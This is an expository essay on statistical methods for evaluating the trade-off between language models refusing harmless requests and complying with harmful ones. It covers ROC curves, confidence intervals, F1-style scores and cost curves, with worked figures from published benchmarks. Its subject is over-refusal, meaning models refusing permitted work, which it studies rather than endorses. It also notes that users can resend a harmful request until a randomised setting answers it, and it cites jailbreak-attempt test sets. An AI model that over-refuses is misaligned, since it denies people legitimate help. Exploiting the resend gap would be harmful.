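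If we remove every setting that some mixture dominates and join the rest with straight lines, we get the upper edge of the convex hull. According to *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026), this is the best curve that random mixing can achieve. *FROC* (2024) extends mixing to three settings, which can reach any point in the triangle between them. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* uses the hull to discard classifiers that can't be the best choice for any rate of harmful cases and any weighting of the errors.

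The hull can include the top right corner, because any system can refuse everything. It should include the bottom left corner only if some setting makes the system refuse nothing.

Many deployers would not accept this kind of randomness. Someone with a harmful request can resend it until it reaches the loose setting. If only the strict setting would refuse the request, the chance of four refusals in a row at p = 0.25 is 0.25⁴, or 0.4 per cent. Assigning each user permanently to one setting would prevent this, but a quarter of users would then have a stricter product for no good reason. A public service that has to treat similar requests alike would struggle to justify that. A deployer that rules out randomness should compare only settings it would use, and the middle setting is then still worth considering.

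### Choosing on one set of prompts and reporting on another

The best result from many settings is usually partly luck. Suppose a developer tests 72 system prompts that all have a true over-refusal rate of 5 per cent. On 250 harmless requests, the model should refuse 12 or 13 under a typical prompt. Under the luckiest of the 72, however, it would refuse only about five, which looks like 2 per cent. On new requests, its rate would return to about 5 per cent. (This assumes that chance affects each prompt independently. Real prompts tend to cause refusals of the same requests, so the exaggeration would be smaller.)

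The remedy is to choose the setting on one set of requests and test it on another. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, steering seemed to make Microsoft's phi-4 slightly more ready to act, but the effect disappeared when they chose the steering strength on half of the examples and tested it on the other half. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that their matched comparisons slightly overstate their detector's performance because they chose its threshold on the same prompts they used to score it.

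Near-copies of a request should stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise a setting that happens to suit one wording in the first half will also do well on its near-copy in the second, and the second half won't be an independent test. In one check, Goehausen and Sousa therefore grouped prompts with very similar text before splitting them.

### How uncertain a point is

A model that refuses 5 of 250 harmless prompts has a measured F of 2 per cent. For a rate r measured on n prompts, Wilson's formula gives the 95 per cent interval as

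[r + k²/2n ± k · √(r(1 − r)/n + k²/4n²)] / (1 + k²/n)

where k is 1.96. With r = 0.02 and n = 250, this is (0.0277 ± 0.0190) / 1.0154, or 0.9 to 4.6 per cent. The true rate could be less than half the measured one or more than twice as high. For Model A, which also had an F of 2 per cent, this uncertainty alone allows a d′ anywhere from about 2.5 to 3.2. The same 2 per cent measured on 1,000 prompts would have an interval of 1.3 to 3.1 per cent.

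There is no such simple formula for the uncertainty of a whole curve, but a researcher can estimate it with the bootstrap, which works by resampling the prompts:

1. From the 250 harmless prompts, draw 250 at random, allowing repeats, and do the same with the harmful prompts.
2. Recalculate F and H at every setting, and any comparison of interest, such as the difference in H at F = 5 per cent.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

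Each draw of a prompt should include all its responses, at every setting. If a model answers each of the 250 prompts ten times, it produces 2,500 responses, but they aren't independent. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.28 points when F = 2 per cent. If the model always refuses five of the prompts and never refuses the others, the correct standard error is 0.89 points.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole groups of related responses. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples paraphrases of the same question as a group. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small, which means the correct ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

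The bootstrap fails if a model refuses none of the 250 prompts, because every resample also gives F = 0. Wilson's formula still gives an upper limit of 1.5 per cent.

Two systems should answer the same prompts wherever possible. Suppose an old system refuses 20 of 250 harmless prompts and a new one refuses 10, nine of which the old one also refused. The new system's refusal rate is 4 percentage points lower. If the systems had answered separate sets of prompts, the 95 per cent interval for this difference would run from −0.1 to 8.1 points, so the new system might be no better. With the same prompts, the systems differ on only 12, and the new system answers 11 of those. The interval is then 1.3 to 6.7 points.

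Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such question-by-question comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) computes the standard error by dividing the variance of the per-question differences by n, the number of questions, and taking the square root. Anyone who compares many pairs of systems, or two curves at many values of F, should also correct for the number of comparisons. The resulting confidence intervals account only for random variation in which prompts were in the test, not for a biased judge or for prompts unlike those of real users.

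### Tuning prompts and a filter together

Products often combine several controls, so their results are scattered points. The points that remain after removing the dominated ones may not form a single curve. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, searched for a set of non-dominated points by varying the system prompt and a content filter around Mistral-7B.

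The system prompt could include any combination of four instructions. JB1 and JB2 told the model not to help users bypass its safety rules, and MW1 and MW2 told it not to write malware. The filter could be off, or it could replace a response with a refusal when a classifier's estimate of harm reached 0.5 or 0.8. The 16 combinations of instructions and three filter settings gave 48 configurations. Abdulkadir's labels, "strict" for 0.8 and "mild" for 0.5, seem reversed.

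The four objectives, all to be minimized, were the average response time and the rates of harmful responses to 50 malware requests, 50 attempts to bypass the safety rules and 50 harmless requests. Four of the 47 configurations listed in the results are undominated on the three rates. The table compares them with the bare model.

| Instructions | Filter threshold | Harmful: malware requests | Harmful: bypass attempts | Harmful: harmless requests |
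|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 48% | 98% | 42% |
| JB1, JB2 | 0.5 | 38% | 90% | 30% |
| JB2, MW2 | 0.5 | 40% | 90% | 20% |
| JB1, JB2, MW2 | 0.5 | 42% | 90% | 16% |
| JB1, JB2, MW1 | 0.5 | 44% | 88% | 22% |

Abdulkadir concluded that combining instructions with a filter gave better results on harmless requests than using a filter alone, but that no configuration did much to stop the bypass attempts. The filter added about 0.1 seconds to responses that took around eight seconds.

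Abdulkadir also tested a faster search with Optuna, a program that uses earlier results to choose the next configuration to try. The search ran 24 trials on 10 requests of each kind, combining the four objectives into one weighted score, and then reran the best five configurations on all 50 requests of each kind. It found configurations about as good as the best from the full search in roughly an eighth of the time. The trials used 720 responses, compared with 7,200 for the full search. Counting the reruns, the reduction in responses was about fivefold, not the tenfold that Abdulkadir reports.

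The study usefully illustrates the method, but its results are weak evidence about refusal trade-offs. Abdulkadir describes the rate on harmless requests as a proxy for over-refusal, but that rate counts responses that the classifier flagged as harmful. Without F among the objectives, the search would not reliably rule out a system that refused every harmless request.

The harmful-response rates are also doubtful, because the same classifier acted as filter and judge. With its threshold at 0.5, the filter replaced every response that scored 0.5 or more with a refusal, yet the judge still labelled 38 to 48 per cent of the final responses to malware requests harmful. If the judge also used a threshold of 0.5, all of those responses must have been refusals inserted by the filter. The classifier scores the request and response together, so it may have flagged these refusals because the requests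 were harmful.

Even with a better judge, 50 requests would be too few to rank these configurations. A rate of 40 per cent has a confidence interval of about 28 to 54 per cent, which includes the malware rates of the bare model and all four undominated configurations. The same 50 requests were also used both to find the best configurations and to report their results.

### What a published curve should state

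- The control, every setting tested, and what stayed fixed, including the model version, system prompt and temperature.
- The sources and numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.
- The judge, and how it counts partial help, clarifying questions and incoherent text.
- The number of refusals of each kind of prompt at every setting, along with the harmful compliance rate.
- At least one measure of ordinary capability at every setting.
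- Which prompts the researchers used to choose a setting and which they used to report its results.
- Intervals from resampling whole prompts, and for a comparison, the interval for the difference on shared prompts.
- Whether the line between points comes from further measurements, random mixing or a fitted formula.

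## F1-style scores and the value judgments in their weights

Model A refuses 80 per cent of harmful requests and 2 per cent of harmless ones, while Model B refuses 97 and 20 per cent. Choosing between them, or between two settings on one curve, means deciding how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to prevent one harmful answer. Many papers combine the two error rates into a single score and favour the system that scores highest. This still weighs one error against the other, but the weights are implicit in the formula.

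### Two formulas, one name

Researchers use the name F1 for two different formulas. The older one is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision depends on the mix of requests in the test, because more harmless requests give a system more chances to refuse wrongly. Van Rijsbergen (1979), in *Evaluation*, a textbook chapter on judging document search, gives the relation. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, then

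precision = πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]

F1 = 2πH / [πH + (1 − π)F + π]

The other formula is the harmonic mean of H and 1 − F:

harmonic-mean score = 2H(1 − F) / (H + 1 − F)

It doesn't contain π, so adding more harmless prompts of the same kind lowers F1 but leaves the harmonic-mean score unchanged, apart from chance.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Refusing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, half the requests harmful | 0.879 | 0.894 | 0.667 |
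| F1, XSTest's mix (44 per cent harmful) | 0.877 | 0.874 | 0.615 |
| F1, one request in a thousand harmful | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Harmonic-mean score, any mix | 0.881 | 0.877 | 0 |

B has the higher F1 when more than about 45 per cent of the requests are harmful; otherwise A does. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, which is just under that share, so A scores higher on it. Two research teams could therefore agree on A's and B's error rates but rank them in opposite orders, because one team used 200 safe prompts and the other used 250.

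When one request in a thousand is harmful, A's F1 is only 0.073, because about 96 per cent of the requests it refuses are harmless. This score usefully describes how A performs in such a product, but it mostly reflects how rare harmful requests are. Van Rijsbergen makes the same distinction for search engines. When relevant documents are rarer in one collection than in another, precision and recall can show which users are better served, but not which engine is better at finding documents.

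### Three published scores

The MB-Score in AOR-Bench, the audio benchmark, is the harmonic mean of H and 1 − F. Yang and colleagues publish the score and F for each model, so readers can work out H.

| Model | F | H | MB-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.2% | 82.6% | 48.0 |
| GPT-Audio | 42.8% | 41.6% | 48.2 |
| MiMo-Audio | 18.0% | 41.2% | 54.8 |
| Gemini 3 | 43.8% | 55.6% | 55.9 |

GPT-Audio refused harmless recordings about as often as harmful ones, as a model refusing at random would. It still scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5, which refused harmful recordings 16 points more often than harmless ones. Refusing half of all recordings at random would score 50, more than either model. Gemini 3 also scored higher than MiMo-Audio, although its gap between H and F was 12 points and MiMo-Audio's was 23.

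*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of formula to measure whether a model given a narrow job, such as scheduling medical appointments, answers questions within that job and refuses the rest. Its Operational Safety score is the harmonic mean of the share of on-topic questions accepted and the share of off-topic questions refused. The refusal share gives equal weight to plain off-topic questions and to the same questions reworded to look on-topic.

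In English, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model scored 80.0 and the largest Qwen-3 model 77.8. Mistral refused 27 per cent of the legitimate questions, while Qwen refused about 1 per cent. Qwen lost because it refused only 28.7 per cent of the reworded questions, against Mistral's 76.4. With plain off-topic questions alone, Qwen would win by 99.2 to 84.5, and with reworded ones alone, Mistral would win by 74.8 to 44.5. The ranking therefore depends on the decision to count the two kinds equally, which few companies' customers are likely to match. (Some of the Chinese and Hindi scores don't follow from the published rates. Gemma 3 27B's rates in Chinese give a score of 45.1, but the table has 22.3.)

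OpenAI's version is the one most easily mistaken for the older F1. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, trained a model with a reward based partly on written rules, such as that a refusal should not be judgmental. They compared it with a model trained only to be helpful and with one trained on people's safety ratings. Their "F1" is the harmonic mean of two rates, Not-Unsafe and Not-Overrefuse. These are the results from human evaluators:

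| Training | Not-Unsafe | Not-Overrefuse | "F1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| People's safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Not-Overrefuse is 1 − F. Not-Unsafe is the share of responses without disallowed content, rather than H, so a safe partial answer counts in the model's favour. The definition also doesn't limit Not-Unsafe to harmful prompts. If it includes responses to harmless prompts, the mix of prompts affects this score too, because nearly every response to an easy harmless prompt will be safe.

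By this score, the helpfulness-only model, which had no safety training, scores higher than the model trained on people's safety ratings. The order reverses with unsafe prompts from WildChat, where the helpfulness-only model's Not-Unsafe rate was 69.3 per cent, against 99.8 for the model trained on safety ratings. Combining these rates with the models' XSTest results in the same way gives scores of 81.7 and 97.6. The rule-trained model would score 97.7, so its lead over the model trained on safety ratings shrinks from about five points to about 0.1.

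### How much a point of H is worth

The harmonic-mean score treats H and 1 − F symmetrically, which makes it look neutral. But the value it gives to an extra point of H depends on where the system already is. Differentiating the score with respect to each rate gives

change per unit of H = 2(1 − F)² / (H + 1 − F)²

change per unit of 1 − F = 2H² / (H + 1 − F)²

Dividing the first by the second shows that one point of H is worth ((1 − F)/H)² points of 1 − F. For Model A, this is (0.98/0.80)², or 1.50. Raising H from 80 to 81 per cent therefore lifts the score to 0.887, as does cutting over-refusal by 1.5 points. For Model B, one point of H is worth only (0.80/0.97)², or 0.68, points of 1 − F.

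The exchange rate depends only on the imbalance between the two rates. It would be 1.50 at A whether the harmful requests were for insults or for nerve agents. Developers of a poetry assistant and a laboratory assistant who both maximise this score are therefore making the same trade.

Van Rijsbergen deliberately built this behaviour into his measure. He assumed that someone searching for documents might give up a unit of precision for one more unit of recall but refuse to repeat the exchange, because each further unit of recall is worth less. He called this decreasing marginal effectiveness. He also wrote that no pair of precision and recall values is better than another in any absolute sense, so a measure has to postulate an ordering, and anyone may challenge its assumptions.

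The assumption is doubtful for refusals. If harmful requests come from different people, preventing ten harmful answers does about as much good when the total falls from 200 to 190 as when it falls from 30 to 20. Over-refusal might work differently, since users may tolerate an occasional needless refusal but leave a product that often refuses them. A developer who believes that could specify how the harm from over-refusal rises with F. The harmonic mean is harder to justify because it makes the value of each rate depend on the other.

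In Van Rijsbergen's general formula, the parameter β sets the relative importance of recall. When precision and recall are equal, a point of recall counts β² times as much as a point of precision, so F2 gives recall four times the weight. (By his formula, the two count equally when recall is β times precision, although the chapter inverts this ratio.) The same parameter works for H and 1 − F, and raising β from 1 to 1.03 is enough to put B ahead of A, so the ranking is very weak evidence of which model is better.

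### Stating the cost instead

The alternative is to state how bad each error is. Let k be the cost of one harmful answer, measured in wrongful refusals. If k is 500, preventing one harmful answer is worth 500 needless refusals. The expected cost per request, in the standard form that Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, use for any two-way classifier, is

cost = π · k · (1 − H) + (1 − π) · F

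If some harmful requests get safe partial help, the harmful compliance rate should replace 1 − H.

Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful. Per thousand requests, A gives 0.2 harmful answers and about 20 wrongful refusals, while B gives 0.03 harmful answers and about 200 wrongful refusals. Replacing A with B prevents 0.17 harmful answers and adds about 180 wrongful refusals, so B is better only if one harmful answer is worse than about 1,058 wrongful refusals.

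Drummond and Holte also recommend comparing every classifier with the two trivial ones, which here means refusing everything and refusing nothing. That gives four ranges:

| Cost of one harmful answer, k | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 25 | Refuse nothing |
| 25 to 1,058 | Model A |
| 1,058 to 26,640 | Model B |
| Above 26,640 | Refuse everything |

These comparisons can reveal mistakes that would be hard to see in a table of scores. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced part of a published experiment that weighted one type of error up to ten times as heavily as the other. On the dataset they used, at ratios of 5 and 10, putting every example in the same class would have done better than any classifier they trained.

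The calculation needs π, H and F for the real product, which test sets rarely supply. Drummond and Holte mention a DNA dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, although the ratio in real DNA is about 1 to 20. If B's F of 20 per cent came from harmless prompts chosen to provoke refusals, its F on ordinary requests could be much lower, and so could the harm from choosing B.

If harmful requests were ten times as common, at one in a hundred, the boundary between A and B would fall to about 105. The ranking depends only on the product of k and the odds of a harmful request, π/(1 − π), so a developer who is unsure about both can vary just that product.

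### The best point on a curve

The same costs determine where to stop on a trade-off curve. A stricter setting raises H by ΔH and F by ΔF. It is worth choosing if the harm it prevents outweighs the refusals it adds, which means that

ΔH / ΔF > (1 − π) / (πk)

The left side is the slope of the curve between the two settings. On a bowed curve the slope falls as the system gets stricter, so the developer should keep tightening until the slope drops to the value on the right side.

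In the XSTest results, the guardrail system prompt raised the Mistral model's H by 64 points and its F by 8.8. If one request in a thousand is harmful, that prompt is worth adding when k is above about 137. Llama 2's original system prompt raised H by 2 points and F by 24, so at that rate it is worth adding only when k is above about 12,000. Both thresholds would probably be lower on ordinary traffic.

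Under the equal-variance assumption, the slope of the curve at any point is e^(d′c), where c is the refusal criterion. We can use this to find the k that would justify a default setting. If one request in a thousand is harmful, A's default is the best point on its curve when k is about 173, and B's is when k is about 4,100. Their developers may never have thought in these terms, but they set the defaults as if they disagreed about k by a factor of more than twenty.

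At k = 1,058, the two defaults have the same expected cost. If A's setting can be adjusted, A's best point is at about F = 7.7 per cent and H = 92.9 per cent, where the expected cost is about a third lower than at either default.

On an equal-variance curve, the harmonic-mean score is always highest at c = 0, where the two error rates are equal and the slope is 1. Choosing a threshold by this score therefore amounts to assuming that k is (1 − π)/π, which is 999 if one request in a thousand is harmful and 99 if one in a hundred is. The score gives harmful requests as a group the same weight as harmless ones, so each harmful request counts for more when harmful requests are rarer.

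F1 also has an implied k of 2/F1 − 1, the number of wrongful refusals that must be avoided to raise F1 as much as refusing one more harmful request does. The best refusal-token setting had an F1 of 0.946 on CoCoNot, which gives an implied k of only about 1.1. The table gives the values for A and B when one request in a thousand is harmful.

| Score | Implied k at A | Implied k at B |
|---|---|---|
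| F1 | 26 | 207 |
| Harmonic-mean score | 1,499 | 680 |

From model A to model B, one implied k rises eightfold and the other falls by more than half. But no one would judge a harmful answer more or less harshly just because a different model gave it.

### Errors of different sizes

A single k treats all harmful answers as equally bad. Suppose 900 of 1,000 harmful requests are minor, with a cost of 100 each if answered, and 100 are severe, with a cost of 10,000 each. Two systems both refuse 90 per cent of the total:

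| | Minor requests refused | Severe requests refused | H | Cost of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 91% | 81% | 90% | 198,100 |
| System 2 | 89% | 99% | 90% | 19,900 |

System 1 does ten times as much damage. If the systems have the same F, they would also tie on every score in this section except one based on separate penalties.

Wrongful refusals also differ in how much harm they do. Refusing to explain how to kill a Python process wastes a minute, but refusing to tell a parent which household chemicals are poisonous could leave a child in danger. An evaluation can account for this by measuring H and F for each kind of request, multiplying each error rate by the harm that error does and by how common that kind of request is, and adding up the results. The harm can also differ between users. Drummond and Holte cite Hilden and Glasziou's medical work, in which the harm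 from a wrong diagnosis varies from patient to patient.

This takes more data than most tests collect. Severe requests are rare, and 100 of them would leave a wide interval around a refusal rate of 99 per cent. A developer could instead set a minimum H for severe requests and use the cost formula for the rest.

### What an area averages over

The area under the trade-off curve (AUC) seems to avoid these choices, because calculating it requires no π, k or threshold. It equals the chance that a guard scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, which makes it a sensible measure of ranking. Under the equal-variance assumption, the AUC is 0.980 for A and 0.973 for B.

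The area can mislead someone choosing which guard to deploy, because it averages H over every F from 0 to 100 per cent. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the slope rule puts a developer above F = 20 per cent only when k is above about 5,800 on A's curve or about 4,100 on B's. Most of the area therefore comes from settings that suit only developers who consider a harmful answer thousands of times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

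This problem is worse when two curves cross. Drummond and Holte quote Adams and Hand, who argued that a measure that integrates over all possible cost ratios is "worthless" if the true ratio is known to lie on one side of the crossing.

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, treats a different problem as more serious. If the developer sets the best threshold for each possible cost ratio, the AUC is equivalent to an average loss over many cost ratios, but the weight on each ratio depends on the classifier's own scores. Comparing two guards by AUC is therefore like judging each by a different view of how bad harmful answers are. Hand's alternative measure uses the same distribution of costs for every classifier.

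Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that this dependence comes from considering only the best thresholds. If the thresholds are instead spread over the data without regard to cost, the AUC is linearly related to the expected loss under a uniform cost distribution that is the same for every model. This gives the AUC a coherent interpretation, but Hand's assumption seems closer to how a careful developer would use a guard, because someone who knows that harmful answers do serious damage will not choose a threshold at random.

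Drummond and Holte's own summary makes its weights explicit. They plot expected cost, rescaled so that getting everything wrong costs 1, against

x = πk / (πk + 1 − π)

which runs from 0, when only wrongful refusals matter, to 1, when only harmful answers do. Each system's operating point becomes a straight line, from F at x = 0 to 1 − H at x = 1. A's line runs from 0.02 to 0.20 and B's from 0.20 to 0.03, and they cross at x = 0.51.

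If every x is equally likely, the average cost is the area under each line, which is 0.110 for A and 0.115 for B. When one request in a thousand is harmful, this assumption puts half the weight on values of k between about 333 and 3,000. A developer who finds that range implausible can use another distribution, an approach that Drummond and Holte take from Adams and Hand.

### The case for a single number

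A team choosing among hundreds of model versions during training needs a rule for ranking them, and a reader can take in one number more easily than a curve. Van Rijsbergen quotes the psychologist John Swets, who wanted a measure of search performance that could be "transmitted simply and immediately apprehended".

But Swets also wanted the measure not to depend on how readily a system retrieved documents, and both F1 and the harmonic-mean score depend on how readily a model refuses. Lowering A's criterion from 0.61 to 0 would raise its harmonic-mean score from 0.881 to 0.926 under the equal-variance assumption, although A would be no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A team that selects models by this score may mostly be selecting those whose two error rates happen to be similar.

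A stronger argument for the harmonic mean is that it penalises extreme systems. One of Mu and colleagues' early models refused every harmless prompt in their evaluation and had a "perfect" safety score. An ordinary average of the two rates would have given that model 50 per cent, but the harmonic mean gives it zero. The older F1 penalises such models much less, since refusing everything scored 0.841 on the refusal-token test. A limit on F would also exclude such a model, and would make explicit how much over-refusal is acceptable.

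People also defend standard scores by arguing that nobody knows the right weights. Lek and colleagues report F1 at the usual threshold of 0.5 partly because the real share of harmful content is often unknown. But F1 doesn't remove that uncertainty, because it uses the share in each benchmark. WildGuard's average F1 in their comparison was 84.8, almost the highest, and Llama Guard 3's was 78.1. A separate column shows that WildGuard blocked 23 per cent of PHTest's harmless but alarming prompts, against about 5 per cent for Llama Guard 3. A reader who saw only the F1 averages would not know that the higher score might come with more blocking of harmless prompts.

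For systems with an adjustable control, H at a fixed F is a better single number, because the only value judgment is the limit set on F, which a product's owner can understand and dispute.

When each system has only one operating point, the results can still be compared across a range of weights, as the table of k did for A and B. For Mu and colleagues' human evaluation, this comparison makes a better case for their method than the difference between 97.1 and 91.7. The helpfulness-only model is best if a point of unsafe content matters less than about 0.3 times as much as a point of over-refusal. The rule-trained model is best between 0.3 and 4.5, and the model trained on people's safety ratings is best above 4.5. On the WildChat and XSTest prompts, that upper limit falls to about 1.06, so the model trained on people's ratings is best if a point of unsafe content matters even slightly more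 than a point of over-refusal.
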